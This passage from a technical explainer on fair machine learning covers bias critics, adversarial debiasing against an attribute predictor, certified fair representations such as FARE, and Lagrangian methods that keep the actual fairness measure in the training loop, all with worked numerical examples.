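Here the weight of bias relative to task loss does not depend on how well the classifier fits, which avoids the fading. But this formula does not take the absolute value of b, so if b is a signed measure, training pushes it down even when it is already negative. On census income data, the networks that Savani and colleagues started from had an average SPD of −0.198. Minimising a signed prediction of SPD would have further disadvantaged the group that already received fewer positive decisions.

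### What goes into the critic

In the pseudocode, the critic's prediction is g(f′(X)), so the critic takes as input the internal features that the classifier computes just before its last layer. In the experiments on tabular data, most of the networks had layers of 32 units, which gives 32 numbers per person. Savani and colleagues explain that the critic concatenates the features of everyone in the minibatch into one long list. For a minibatch of 128 people, that list has 4,096 entries, and the critic has to compute a single number from them.

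According to the pseudocode, the program does not separately give the critic anyone's group or true outcome. SPD depends on the group, and EOD depends on both. The critic can recover this information only to the extent that the classifier's features contain it. They may well contain some of it, since Savani and colleagues include the protected attribute among the classifier's inputs, and a classifier trained to predict repayment has features related to repayment. But a classifier can also discard much of its input. By contrast, the adversary in *Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning* (2018), which predicts the protected attribute instead of the bias, can take extra inputs depending on the fairness definition.

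The critic's input does not include the last layer either. Changing a weight in that layer has no effect on f′(X), so ∇b is zero for all its weights, and they receive only the task gradient. Suppose one of the 32 features closely tracks sex and the last layer gives it a large weight. Setting that weight to zero could remove much of the bias, but the critic provides no gradient for it and can only change the features that the earlier layers compute.

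The pseudocode also doesn't specify the threshold that step 2 needs to turn scores into decisions, and nothing passes the threshold chosen in step 7 back to step 2. The critic could therefore learn the bias at a threshold of 0.5 while the finished classifier uses 0.4. The bias can differ greatly between the two. In the earlier example with ten people per group and equal average scores, SPD is 0.80 at a threshold of 0.5 and 0 at 0.4, because at 0.4 the classifier approves everyone.

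These limits are inferred from the pseudocode, and the program Savani and colleagues ran may differ from it. In the instructions for their first released code, they ask users for the name of the network's last layer, which a program would need if it cut the network before that layer. This is weak evidence about the critic, because detoxai also requires the name for random perturbation, which has no critic. Its code uses the name to attach the chosen threshold to the model's output.

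The instructions are also inconsistent with the pseudocode on the meaning of λ. In the instructions, λ = 0.9 gives an almost fully debiased model. In the pseudocode from the same period, λ multiplies the cross-entropy, so 0.9 would put most of the weight on accuracy. The pseudocode is not a reliable guide to how the software behaves, at least in this respect.

Anyone who reimplements the method should check that the critic's input depends on the classifier's weights. detoxai builds its image critic from convolutional filters, and such a critic could be trained on raw images. Its gradient would then be zero for every classifier weight, because raw images do not change when the classifier does, and the predicted bias would only enlarge the steps towards accuracy. The critic might still predict bias quite well, since some minibatches contain more of the people whom the classifier treats differently.

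### What a least-squares critic converges to

Training on squared error has a well-known ideal result. Let z be the features of everyone in the minibatch and M(z) the average measured bias over all minibatches with those features. For any critic g,

average of (μ − g(z))² = average of (μ − M(z))² + average of (M(z) − g(z))²

The first term on the right doesn't depend on the critic, and the second is smallest when g(z) = M(z). With enough data and a flexible enough network, the critic's prediction therefore approaches the average bias given the features. This prediction can be steadier than the measurements the critic was trained on, because chance variation that the features cannot explain averages out.

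The disadvantage appears when the program uses the slope of M. Take a large minibatch with equal numbers of women and men. Its SPD is the average, over everyone in it, of 2 for each approved woman, −2 for each approved man and 0 for each refused person. The ideal critic knows who is approved, because with a fixed last layer and threshold the decision follows from the features. It does not know who is a woman, so its prediction is roughly the average of

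2 × ŷᵢ × [P(woman | zᵢ) − P(man | zᵢ)]

where zᵢ are person i's features. Now consider an approved man whose features are ones that 80% men and 20% women share. He contributes 2 × (0.2 − 0.8) = −1.2 to the prediction. If a change in the weights moves his features to a region that is half men and half women, and the classifier still approves him, his contribution rises to 0. The predicted bias shrinks, although the decision about him is the same and his real contribution is still −2.

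The critic's gradient therefore partly pushes the classifier to hide group membership, which is also the aim of training against an attribute adversary. If training removed all information about sex from the features, SPD would be zero whatever the last layer did with them. But removing only some of that information may change no decisions. Further critic training can correct the prediction, since the region that used to be half men now contains more men.

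The ideal critic, which predicts the bias perfectly, would also bring back most of the flatness it was supposed to remove. The decision ŷᵢ is a step function of the features, so M(z) jumps wherever a decision flips and varies between jumps only through the group probabilities. In practice, a network with limited size and training time draws a ramp across each jump, and the ramp supplies a slope. The critic then works much like the sigmoid with a temperature, except that the developer does not choose the width of the ramp. The width depends on the critic's size, how long it trains, and how much the classifier's last layer has moved between rounds.

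### Accurate values and inaccurate slopes

Step 3 trains the critic to predict the right values, but step 5 also uses its slopes, and accurate values do not guarantee accurate slopes. Suppose that a critic's error is 0.01 × sin(1000x), where x is one of its inputs. The error never exceeds 0.01, a fifth of the tolerance of 0.05, but the error's slope is 10 × cos(1000x), which reaches 10. If the underlying trend in the bias has a slope of 1, the critic's slope varies between −9 and 11 and has the wrong sign for 47% of the values of x.

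Removing this ripple completely would reduce the critic's mean squared error by only 0.00005. In a minibatch of 64 women and 64 men, each with a 50% chance of approval, sampling noise alone contributes about 0.008, more than 150 times as much. A critic whose loss has stopped falling may therefore still have useless slopes. The sine wave is an extreme case, and errors that vary more slowly do less damage. Averaging over many minibatches also helps if the errors in the slopes differ from one minibatch to the next, but not if the critic makes the same error every time. A classifier that follows the slope also tends to move towards places where the critic underestimates the bias.

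Conversely, a critic whose predictions are 0.10 too low everywhere has perfect slopes but wrong values. The coefficient in step 5 depends on the value, so a true bias of 0.12 would appear as 0.02. The penalty would switch off, and the slopes would have no effect on the classifier. The multiplicative loss therefore needs both the values and the slopes to be approximately right.

The actual bias measure has no useful slopes for the critic to copy, so a developer can't train the critic on slopes directly in the usual way but can compare finite changes instead. The program takes a step the critic recommends, remeasures the actual bias on the full validation set, and checks whether the change resembles the predicted one.

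An experiment in the appendix of *Post-Hoc Methods for Debiasing Neural Networks* suggests that SPD, though flat for tiny changes to a network's weights, follows a usable, nearly linear trend over changes of around 10%. Savani and colleagues trained ten networks and made 1,000 altered copies of each by multiplying every weight by a random number with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.1. They measured each copy's SPD on test data, then fitted linear models to predict SPD from the random multipliers. These models explained 86% of the variation in SPD on average. This figure would mean little if they computed it on the same copies they used for fitting, because each network has far more weights than copies.

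The same experiment shows why a critic has to be trained again for each classifier. The ten networks had the same architecture and differed only in their random starting points. In each network, a small fraction of the weights accounted for most of the bias, but these weights differed from one network to the next.

### Other learned stand-ins

The basic idea applies well beyond fairness. If a program can compute a score but not differentiate it, a developer can collect examples of the score, train a network to predict it, and use the network's gradient in place of the missing one. The linear models in the appendix take changes to the weights as input, so their coefficients directly estimate how each weight affects the bias. The critic takes features instead, so getting a gradient for the weights also requires the chain rule.

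Savani and colleagues use another learned stand-in in layer-wise optimisation, one of their gradient-free methods. It fits an ensemble of decision trees that predicts the objective from the weights of a single layer, together with an estimate of its own uncertainty. In the version that minimises the objective, the program next tries the weights with the lowest value of

predicted objective − β × uncertainty

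where β sets how much the search favours weights it knows little about. The ensemble has no useful slope, since decision trees are step functions. In exchange, the search tests its proposals on the actual objective, so a bad prediction wastes a trial and then becomes new training data. In adversarial fine-tuning, the classifier takes m′ steps on the critic's word before the program measures the bias again.

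For the most common measures, a formula already provides what a critic has to learn. Marcinkevičs and colleagues use an average-score formula for SPD and EOD in the same fine-tuning setting, and they point out that adversarial fine-tuning has more hyperparameters and more learnable parameters than their own methods. Their formula also works without inferring anyone's group or true outcome from features. In addition to λ, ε and δ, detoxai's version of the critic method has separate settings for the critic's filters, learning rate and number of iterations. The critic makes most sense when a measure is hard to write as a smooth function of the scores, or when it comes from an auditing program that the developer cannot change.

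*Estimating and Improving Fairness with Adversarial Learning* (2021) combines a bias critic with an attribute adversary. The two share a small convolutional network whose two layers have 16 and 32 channels. The adversary's output goes through a sigmoid, and the critic averages its outputs over the minibatch to predict the fairness score.

A critic that applies the same function to each person and averages the results gives the same answer in any order, which is appropriate because the bias of a minibatch does not depend on the order of the people in it. It can also process the whole validation set at once. A critic that concatenates the people's features has different weights for each position, so it has to learn from examples that the order is irrelevant. It also works only for minibatches of one size, so detoxai drops any incomplete batch at the end of a pass.

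An average suits SPD well because, if women make up a share q of every minibatch, SPD is exactly the average of 1/q for each approved woman, −1/(1 − q) for each approved man and 0 for everyone else. When the share varies between minibatches, the match is only approximate, because SPD divides by the actual numbers of women and men in each minibatch. The approximation is worse for small groups and for EOD, which counts only people with a positive true outcome.

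The 2021 paper also uses the critic to estimate the classifier's bias on new data. On batches of test data, the critic's predictions were closer to the measured SPD when the loss included an orthogonality term, which is meant to keep the critic and the adversary from being redundant. A hospital that does not record its patients' protected attributes could use such an estimate as a warning that a classifier has become less fair. This use depends only on the accuracy of the critic's values, so it avoids the problem with slopes. But the critic can infer group membership only from patterns in its training data, and its estimate could be wrong if new patients differ from those in the training data.

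## Training an adversary to predict the protected attribute

An attribute adversary, unlike a bias critic, predicts each person's protected attribute from the classifier's score or internal features. The adversary learns to make these predictions accurately, while the classifier learns to predict outcomes and make the adversary's predictions fail. If a lender's scores contain no information about sex, women and men have the same approval rate at every threshold. The adversary's loss varies smoothly with the scores, so it provides the gradient that statistical parity difference (SPD) lacks.

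*Censoring Representations with an Adversary* (2015) applied this idea to a network's internal features (its representation). *Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning*, by Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell, applied it to the score, a method called adversarial debiasing. Developers still use such adversaries. For example, *FairEnc* (2026), a glaucoma-detection model, is trained against one that predicts several attributes at once.

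### What the adversary receives

The choice of fairness measure determines what the adversary sees:

- For statistical parity, it receives only the score.
- For equalised odds, it receives the score and the true outcome.
- For equal opportunity, it receives the score, but trains only on people whose true outcome is positive.

In each case it needs the score itself, because the yes-or-no decision would block the gradient.

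For equalised odds, the adversary must also receive the true outcome, because outcomes can reveal something about the group, which this measure allows. In the lender's table, 40% of women and 50% of men repaid. An adversary given only who repaid can reach a cross-entropy of 0.688, slightly better than the 0.693 of random guessing. The classifier satisfies equalised odds if adding the score to the adversary's inputs does not bring the best possible loss below 0.688.

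### The update rule

At each step, the program first adjusts the adversary's weights to lower the adversary's loss. It then changes the classifier's weights w by

w ← w − η × (g − proj_h g − α × h)

Here g is the gradient of the classifier's loss and h is the gradient of the adversary's loss, both with respect to the classifier's weights. The term −α × h raises the adversary's loss. The rule also removes the projection, proj_h g = ((g · h)/(h · h)) × h, which is the part of g that lies along h.

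Suppose the classifier has two weights, with g = (2, 1), h = (1, 0) and α = 0.2. The table shows the approximate change in each loss, divided by the step size.

| Update uses | Classifier's loss | Adversary's loss |
|---|---|---|
| g | −5.0 | −2.0 |
| g − αh | −4.6 | −1.8 |
| g − proj_h g | −1.0 | 0.0 |
| g − proj_h g − αh | −0.6 | +0.2 |

Without the projection, the adversary's loss falls despite the penalty, which means it can better predict the group from the scores. The full rule raises the adversary's loss, but the classifier improves much more slowly.

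The projection can also remove a useful part of the step. If g were (−2, 1), ordinary training would already raise the adversary's loss. The projection would remove the part of the step that does this, even though that part would have made the classifier both more accurate and fairer.

### The guarantee and its assumptions

Zhang and colleagues prove that the score is independent of the attribute if an adversary that makes the best possible use of the score has a loss no lower than that of a guess based only on each group's overall share. This is because any information about the attribute in the score would lower the best achievable loss. The same result holds for equalised odds, except that the comparison is with a guess based on the true outcome.

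Under a separate proposition, training reaches this point if both networks converge. The proposition assumes that the adversary's loss is convex in the adversary's weights and concave in the classifier's, but most uses of neural networks violate these assumptions, according to a footnote. In practice, the first models often ended up closer to statistical parity than to equalised odds. Raising α over time while shrinking the step size helped.

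On census income data, the final model nearly satisfied equalised odds. The gap between men's and women's false positive rates fell from 6.7 percentage points to 0.5, and the gap in true positive rates fell from 8.3 to 1.1, while accuracy fell from 86.0% to 84.5%. The true positive gap narrowed mainly because the men's rate fell from 63% to 57%, while the women's rate stayed at about 55%.

The guarantee holds only if the adversary's loss reaches exactly the chance level. With equal numbers of women and men and approval rates of 45% and 55%, the best adversary that sees only decisions would have a loss of 0.688, compared with 0.693 at chance. That difference could be missed on a training curve, but the SPD is 0.10, twice the 0.05 tolerance that Savani and colleagues used.

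### Hiding the attribute is stricter than equal approval rates

Suppose half of the women score 0.6 and half score 0.4, while half of the men score 0.9 and half score 0.1. At a threshold of 0.5, the lender approves half of each group, so SPD is 0. An adversary can still identify everyone's sex from the score, because only men have extreme scores.

To defeat this adversary, the classifier must give both groups the same distribution of scores. That could mean moving the men's scores to 0.4 and 0.6, which discards information if the extreme scores were accurate. But the lender can then change the threshold without creating a gap in approval rates. With the original scores, a threshold of 0.7 would approve half of the men and no women.

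A simpler adversary, logistic regression on the score, would not detect the difference. It does no better than chance whenever the two groups have the same average score, as they do here, so training against it enforces the same condition as the average-score formula. For the census data, Zhang and colleagues used a logistic adversary that can steepen the score until it resembles the yes-or-no decision. Given only the score, that adversary would also do no better than chance here, because both groups' scores are symmetric around 0.5.

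### The adversary beside the bias critic

| | Bias critic | Attribute adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Predicts | The measured bias of a minibatch | Each person's protected attribute |
| Input | Internal features of everyone in the minibatch | One person's score or features, plus the true outcome for equalised odds |
| Labels from a minibatch of 128 | 1 | 128 |
| What a perfect network would certify | The average measured bias of minibatches with these features, at the threshold used in training | An upper limit on the gap at every threshold |
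| Measures it can serve | Any measure that a program can compute | Statistical parity, equal opportunity and equalised odds |

The adversary cannot directly target a measure such as treatment equality, because the ratio of false negatives to false positives can be equal across groups even when the group can be predicted from the score. It can, however, handle a continuous attribute such as age without dividing people into groups.

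The upper limit comes from treating the lender's decisions as guesses about sex. Guessing "man" for everyone approved and "woman" for everyone refused is right for 50% of the men and 54% of the women in the lender's table. The average is 52%, and 2 × 0.52 − 1 = 0.04, the size of the SPD. Every approval rule yields a guess in this way, so for any rule that uses the same information,

|SPD| ≤ 2 × (best adversary's average accuracy over the two groups) − 1

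*Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations* (2018), which introduced the LAFTR method, proves a bound of this kind for classifiers trained on a representation.

### Does a failed adversary mean the attribute is gone?

A developer who trusts adversarial training reasons as follows:

1. The adversary guesses the attribute no better than chance.
2. If the attribute were recoverable, this adversary would have recovered it.
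3. Therefore the attribute is absent from what the adversary sees.
4. Therefore no classifier that uses only this information can treat the groups differently.

The developer can measure the adversary's accuracy, and the bound justifies the last step. The main objection is to the assumption that this adversary would have found any remaining trace of the protected attribute. The adversary may be too small to detect some patterns, and training may not have found its best weights. The bound requires the accuracy of the best possible adversary, and the trained adversary's accuracy is only a lower limit on that.

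The objection is weaker when the adversary receives only the score, because a developer can directly compare two distributions of a single number. Internal features may consist of dozens or hundreds of numbers, and any combination of them may contain information about the attribute.

Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, tested the assumption on tweets. They trained a network to predict sentiment while an adversary tried to predict the author's race from the network's features. The race labels were inferred from dialect and location, and each group wrote half of the tweets, so chance accuracy was 50%. After 50 epochs the adversary's accuracy was 49.0%. They then froze the network and trained a new classifier, the attacker, on its features. The attacker's accuracy was 56.0%, and 59.7% on tweets not used in the adversarial training.

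The attacker had the same architecture and training data as the adversary, so the adversary's size cannot explain the difference in their accuracy. A more likely reason is that the adversary trained on features that kept changing, while the attacker trained on fixed ones. Adversarial training removed some of the information about the protected attribute, since an attacker reached a higher accuracy, 64.5%, on a network trained without an adversary.

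Elazar and Goldberg also tried stronger adversaries. Widening the hidden layer from 300 units to as many as 8,000 did not help on this task, and giving the adversary five times the weight left sentiment accuracy at chance. Using five adversaries at once reduced the attacker's accuracy to 54.8%, but with ten the network could not learn the main task. No setting removed the attribute completely on any of their tasks.

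A stronger or different attacker can find much more information about the protected attribute than the adversary used in training. In *Fair Normalizing Flows*, Balunović, Ruoss and Vechev (2021) attacked three adversarial methods on census income data, with sex as the protected attribute.

| Method | Accuracy of adversaries like those in training | Accuracy of other attackers |
|---|---|---|
| MaxEnt-ARL | 50.0% | 85.2% |
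| LAFTR | 72.1% | 84.6% |
| Adversarial Forgetting | 66.7% | 74.5% |

LAFTR's adversary had one hidden layer of 8 neurons, while the attacker had three layers of 200 neurons each. For the other two methods, simple preprocessing of the features was enough for the attack to succeed.

The same paper shows that adversarial training can fail even when a perfect solution exists. In an artificial dataset, the two groups are mirror images, and reversing the sign of one group's features hides group membership without losing any information about the outcome. Across 100 random starts, adversarial training rarely found a representation that hid group membership.

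Later tests also found that adversarial training can leave information about the protected attribute in a representation. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference*, set limits on SPD and trained new models on the representations from several methods. LAFTR and four others exceeded the limits more often when the new model's task was to infer the attribute. Paul, Ferrari and colleagues (2026), in *Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability*, adversarially trained a model to predict the age of mice from gene activity, but a separate logistic regression still recovered considerable information about the attributes the model was meant to hide. Shkabrii, Beer and colleagues (2026), in *FairSplit*, penalise statistical dependence directly instead of using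 an adversary, and a nonlinear classifier could still recover the attribute from the features used for prediction.

These results do not show that the original classifier makes unequal decisions, since its last layer may not use the remaining traces of the protected attribute. In *Deep Fair Learning* (2025), a version of LAFTR reduced the gap in true positive rates between women and men from 26.7 to 2.2 percentage points on a face-image task. Recovery of the attribute matters most when someone else will train a new classifier on the same features, or when the developer relies on the adversary's failure to predict the attribute instead of measuring the decisions.

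### Representations with a certificate

One reply to the objection is to test larger attackers and see whether their accuracy levels off. *FairNVT* (2026), which hides attributes by adding noise, reports that attacker accuracy rises by only about 1% as attackers grow from 3 to 10 hidden layers. This is reassuring, but it doesn't prove that the attribute is hidden, because a different kind of attacker might still succeed. Certified methods instead limit what any attacker could achieve.

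Balunović and colleagues use normalizing flows, which are invertible networks that make it possible to calculate how likely each representation is in each group. The best adversary picks the group in which the representation is more likely, and its accuracy is at most (1 + Δ)/2, where Δ is the statistical distance between the groups' representations. This distance is not differentiable either, so training minimises a smooth upper bound on it.

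On the census data, the bound on an attacker's accuracy was 61.1%, and the trained attacker reached 59.6%. Accuracy on the income task was 84.4%, compared with about 86% for the adversarial methods. A bound of 61.1% still allows an SPD of up to 0.22. The guarantee also depends on estimates of how the original data are distributed, and the lender must know each applicant's group to choose the right network.

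Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2022), in *FARE*, avoid estimating those distributions by allowing only a finite number of representations. A decision tree sorts people into cells, and everyone in a cell gets the same representation. The program can then find the best adversary by counting. For example:

| | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| Men | 40% | 30% | 30% |

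The best adversary guesses "woman" in cell 1 and "man" in cell 3, and either guess does equally well in cell 2. Its average accuracy is ½ × (0.50 + 0.30 + 0.30) = 0.55, so no classifier can have an SPD larger than 0.10. A lender who approves only cell 3 reaches that limit.

The percentages come from a sample, so FARE adds a margin for sampling error. In one test on health data, a classifier had a measured SPD of 26.2%, and the certified limit was 39.1%, with 95% confidence. Jovanović and colleagues then trained 24 other classifiers on the same representations, half of them to be as unfair as possible, and all had SPDs below that limit. The limit can be much looser, as on another task where the measured SPD was at most 20% but the certified limit was 73%. The coarse cells also reduced accuracy, by up to about 1.5 percentage points on income data.

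Luo and colleagues' method, FRG, lets the developer choose the limit in advance. It trains a representation on one part of the data, then trains a separate adversary on the same part. It measures the adversary's SPD on held-out data and returns the representation only if the upper end of a confidence interval is below the limit. In their experiments, FRG stayed within the limit with a probability of at least 90%. However, its guarantee for every possible classifier assumes an optimal adversary, which FRG can only approximate through training. FRG therefore also relies on the disputed assumption, although training the adversary separately on a fixed representation makes it more plausible.

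### One discriminator for many subgroups

A classifier can treat women and men equally overall but still disadvantage women from one ethnic minority. Checking every combination soon becomes impractical, since 18 yes-or-no attributes define 262,144 subgroups. *Doubly-Regressing Approach for Subgroup Fairness* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) handles many subgroups with one adversary, called a discriminator.

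The developer first lists the M groups to protect. Kim and colleagues include the groups defined by one or two attributes, and every full combination above a minimum size. For person i and group m, the label cᵢₘ is 1 if the person belongs to the group and −1 otherwise. A list of weights v, whose squares sum to 1, combines these labels into one number:

tᵢ = v₁cᵢ₁ + v₂cᵢ₂ + … + v_M cᵢ_M

The discriminator d turns each person's score sᵢ into another number, d(sᵢ). Kim and colleagues define the surrogate through a modified version of R², the usual measure of fit in regression, which simplifies to

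D = 2 × Cov(t, d(s)) / Var(t)

The name "doubly regressing" refers to learning both t and d. If v selects a single group, D is the average of d(s) inside the group minus the average outside it. This is the smooth formula for SPD with a learned curve in place of the yes-or-no decision. In the experiments, d was a sigmoid of a linear function of the score, so training could adjust both its centre and steepness. In the example where only men had extreme scores, a steep sigmoid centred on 0.75 would give a gap of 0.5.

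Training alternates between two steps:

1. Change the classifier to lower its ordinary loss plus λ times a transformed version of |D|, with d and v fixed.
2. Change d and v to raise that version of |D|, with the classifier fixed, and rescale v.

Gradient descent can't choose the worst group from a list, because a discrete choice has no slope, but it can adjust the weights in v gradually. The largest |D| is at least as large as the worst group's gap, because v can select that group alone. The transformation, which Kim and colleagues add for numerical stability, never makes |D| smaller, so the maximum is still an upper bound on that gap. On a dataset of online comments, v usually ended up close to selecting a single group, so the surrogate was close to the worst gap. In a test on artificial data, increasing the number of subgroups from 16 to 16,384 lengthened the running time by only 27%.

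As with any adversary, the upper bound assumes that training has found the best d and v. If it has not, the computed value can be lower than the worst gap. The method also omits very small subgroups. In a dataset of 1,994 US communities described by 18 attributes, only five of the 1,180 subgroups present contained more than 1% of the data. Kim and colleagues found that lowering the minimum size did not guarantee fairness for the smallest subgroups.

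## Keeping the actual measure in the training loop

Gradient descent needs a proxy because it uses slopes, but other parts of a training program need only values. The program can compute the actual measure, say 0.12, from the yes-or-no decisions at any time and use it to decide whether to penalise unfairness more heavily, when to stop or which threshold to use. A developer can therefore use the proxy for the gradient and the actual measure for everything else.

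### A penalty weight that follows the actual gap

Instead of choosing a penalty weight λ by hand, the developer can set a limit, for example that the gap in approval rates may be at most 0.05. The usual way to train under such a limit is to combine it with the loss in one expression, the Lagrangian:

L = loss + λ × (gap − allowed gap)

The program lowers L by adjusting the network's weights and raises it by adjusting λ. The first adjustment needs the slope of the gap, which is zero almost everywhere. The second does not, because the slope of L with respect to λ is just the gap minus the allowed gap. Cotter, Jiang and Sridharan (2018), in *Two-Player Games for Efficient Non-Convex Constrained Optimization*, concluded that only the network's update needs a proxy. In the simplest version, the penalty weight follows the actual measure:

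λ ← max(0, λ + η × (actual gap − allowed gap))

With an actual gap of 0.12, an allowed gap of 0.05 and a step size η of 1, λ rises by 0.07, for instance from 0.50 to 0.57. If the gap then shrinks to 0.03, λ falls by 0.02. The maximum keeps λ from becoming negative, because a negative λ would reward unfairness.

Unlike the fixed penalties described so far, which settle at a compromise, λ accumulates past violations and keeps rising until the model meets the constraint. *SAMBAR* (2026), a training method for robots, uses a similar multiplier for this reason.

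The choice of gap used to update λ also matters. In the earlier example with ten people per group and equal average scores, the average-score formula gives a gap of 0, but the actual gap is 0.80. Each update would lower λ by 0.05 if it used the formula's gap, but raise it by 0.75 if it used the actual gap.

### The proxy-Lagrangian game

Cotter and colleagues treat training as a game between two players, meaning two update rules with different objectives. With one constraint, the players share two weights, λ₁ and λ₂, which are never negative and add up to 1:

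- The model player adjusts the network to minimise λ₁ × loss + λ₂ × (proxy gap limit violation).
- The weight player adjusts λ₁ and λ₂ to maximise λ₂ × (actual gap limit violation).

A violation is the gap minus the allowed gap. The gap is measured on the proxy in the first line and on the model's decisions in the second. While the gap in the decisions exceeds the allowed gap, the weight player moves weight from λ₁ to λ₂, so fairness counts for more. Once the gap is within the limit, the weight player moves weight back to the loss.

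The program saves T models along the way and then draws one at random, with a probability proportional to the λ₁ in force when it saved that model. Models from periods when the limit was badly broken therefore count for little. Cotter and colleagues prove two bounds on the average result:

average actual violation ≤ ε_λ / λ̄₁

average loss ≤ (lowest loss of any model that satisfies the proxy constraint) + (ε_θ + ε_λ) / λ̄₁

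Here λ̄₁ is the average of λ₁, and the two ε terms measure how much better each player could have done in hindsight. Under the theorem's conditions, both terms shrink in proportion to 1/√T. The first bound applies to the actual measure, which is the point of the method. The second is weaker because it compares the result only with models that satisfy the proxy constraint, so an overly strict proxy can still reduce accuracy.

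The theorem also assumes that the proxy violation is never smaller than the actual one. The average-score formula fails this condition. Cotter and colleagues use hinge functions instead, which rise in a straight line and always lie on or above the yes-or-no step. The assumption about the optimiser is harder to meet. The proof covers gradient descent only for convex problems. For neural networks, it requires an optimiser that always gets close to the best possible model, and Cotter and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary gradient descent doesn't guarantee this.

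They tested the method on census income data with linear models. The constraints required the true positive rates of women, men, Black people and white people each to be at least 95% of the overall rate.

| Training | Test error | Women's rate, as % of overall | Black people's rate, as % of overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 14.2% | 89.5% | 81.6% |
| Hinge for both players | 15.5% | 106% | 111% |
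| Hinge for the model, actual measure for the weights | 14.2% | 94.4% | 94.9% |

When both players used hinge functions, training overshot the target and the model made more errors. Training with the actual measure met the target almost exactly without losing accuracy, reaching 95.0% on the training data but missing slightly on the test data.

In a longer paper with seven datasets, Cotter and colleagues found a less consistent benefit. They compared mixtures of models from all-hinge training with mixtures from the simple additive update above. On training data, the additive version had lower error on six datasets and never had larger constraint violations. On test data, there was often a trade-off between error and constraint violations. When matching business listings, for example, the additive version cut the error from 25% to 21% but raised the worst violation from 0.03 to 0.08. They judged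 the evidence on test performance inconclusive but still advised developers not to use the hinge for both players.

### Why the answer may be a mixture of models

Suppose training can reach only two models. The first has a loss of 0.30 and a gap of 0.12, and the second has a loss of 0.40 and no gap. With an allowed gap of 0.05, their penalised losses are 0.30 + 0.07λ and 0.40 − 0.05λ. The first model has the lower penalised loss until λ reaches about 0.83, after which the second does.

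Starting from zero, λ rises by 0.07 per update and reaches 0.84 after twelve updates. Training then switches to the second model, λ falls to 0.79, and training switches back. Training never settles on one model because neither has a gap of exactly 0.05. In the long run, it spends 5/12 of its time on the first model and 7/12 on the second. A lender who chose between them at random in those proportions would have an average gap of 0.05 and an average loss of 0.358, compared with a loss of 0.40 for the only single model within the limit.

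In a convex problem, averaging the weights of the saved models would give a single model at least as good as the mixture. This guarantee does not hold for neural networks. When Cotter and colleagues trained a neural network on COMPAS, a dataset on reoffending, they saw both the error and the constraint violations oscillate.

A mixture of hundreds of networks would be impractical, but a linear program can shrink it by choosing the best probabilities for the saved models from their measured losses and actual constraint violations. With m constraints, at most m + 1 models need a nonzero probability. In the census experiment, this reduced 100 saved models to 3.

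Even a small mixture can give two identical applicants different decisions. Cotter and colleagues note that people may find this less fair even if it improves the fairness measure. Mixtures also take more memory and are harder to test. In practice, the best single saved model usually did about as well as the mixture.

### When a larger penalty weight changes nothing

The actual measure can show that a model is unfair, but gradient descent needs the proxy's slope to correct it. Suppose the model player uses the squared difference in average scores, again in the example where both averages are 0.55. The actual gap of 0.80 raises λ by 0.75 at every update, so λ is 750 after 1,000 updates. But λ multiplies the slope of the squared difference, which is still zero, so the penalty adds nothing to the gradient.

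An extremely steep sigmoid has nearly the same problem. At a temperature of 0.001, its slope for the people in this example was about 2 × 10⁻¹⁹. For the product of λ and this slope to reach 1, λ would have to grow to 5 × 10¹⁸, which would take almost 7 × 10¹⁸ updates.

The developer can solve the first problem by replacing the squared difference with two one-sided limits, one on group A's approval rate minus group B's and one on the reverse, each with its own λ. The average-score version of the first limit has a nonzero slope even when the averages are equal. Because the actual gap exceeds only that limit, only its λ rises, and training lowers group A's scores relative to group B's. The actual measure then determines both the direction and the strength of the correction, much as it sets the sign in bias gradient descent/ascent.

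A larger λ also cannot make up for a bias critic that sends no gradient to the classifier's last layer.

### Where other methods use the actual measure

*Lagrangian Duality for Constrained Deep Learning* (Fioretto, Tran and colleagues, 2020) also raises penalty weights during training, but it uses the proxy to update both the model and the penalty weights. The method trains an extra network for each group and requires the two networks to have the same average output. After each epoch, the penalty weight λ rises in proportion to the remaining difference between these averages. The paper uses the actual SPD only to report results.

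Those results still show the value of adjusting λ. On a bank marketing dataset, a fixed λ of 1 left SPD at 0.45, about where it was without a constraint. Adjusting λ lowered SPD to 0.12, while accuracy fell only from 82.6% to 81.4%. But an update based on average outputs cannot detect the gap that remains in the decisions.

*FairGrad* (Maheshwari and Perrot, 2022) instead reweights each group in the ordinary loss. On every minibatch, it measures how far the model's actual decisions advantage or disadvantage each group, then raises the weights of disadvantaged groups and lowers those of advantaged ones. The gradient comes from each group's cross-entropy.

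The lender's table shows how this works for equal accuracy. The classifier is wrong about 30% of the women, 20% of the men and 25% of everyone, so accuracy minus the overall accuracy is −0.05 for women and +0.05 for men. At the recommended rate of 0.01, one update changes the group weights from 0.5 each to 0.5005 for women and 0.4995 for men. If the gap persisted for 1,000 updates, the weights would reach 1 for women and 0 for men. Further updates would make the men's weight negative, and training would then increase the loss on men.

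Maheshwari and Perrot allow negative weights because they prove that equal accuracy sometimes requires them, for instance when even the most accurate possible model for one group leaves it worse off than the other group. They connect the use of negative weights to levelling down, in which a model becomes fairer by treating the better-off group worse.

FairGrad can also be used to fine-tune trained models. Maheshwari and Perrot tested this on an image network that predicts gender from faces. The average gap between each racial group's rate of positive decisions and the overall rate was 0.011, compared with 0.045 for ordinary fine-tuning, while accuracy was 84.0% compared with 86.9%. Like the critic's multiplicative loss, the method becomes less effective when a network fits its training data almost perfectly, because the group weights then multiply gradients close to zero.

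Agarwal and colleagues' reductions approach (2018) turns the constraint into penalties and credits for individual decisions. Suppose the lender wants to limit how far men's approval rate exceeds women's, and the weight on that gap, λ, is 0.2. Each error on the 200 borrowers adds 1/200 = 0.005 to the error rate. Approving one more woman lowers the gap by 1/100, for a credit of 0.2/100 = 0.002, and approving one more man brings a penalty of the same size.

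| Wrong decision | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing someone who would repay | 0.007 | 0.003 |
| Approving someone who would default | 0.003 | 0.007 |

Any learning program that accepts a weight for each example can train on these costs. The program then measures the actual gap, changes λ and trains again. If λ exceeded 0.5, approving a woman who would default would have a negative cost, so the program would relabel her as a positive example.

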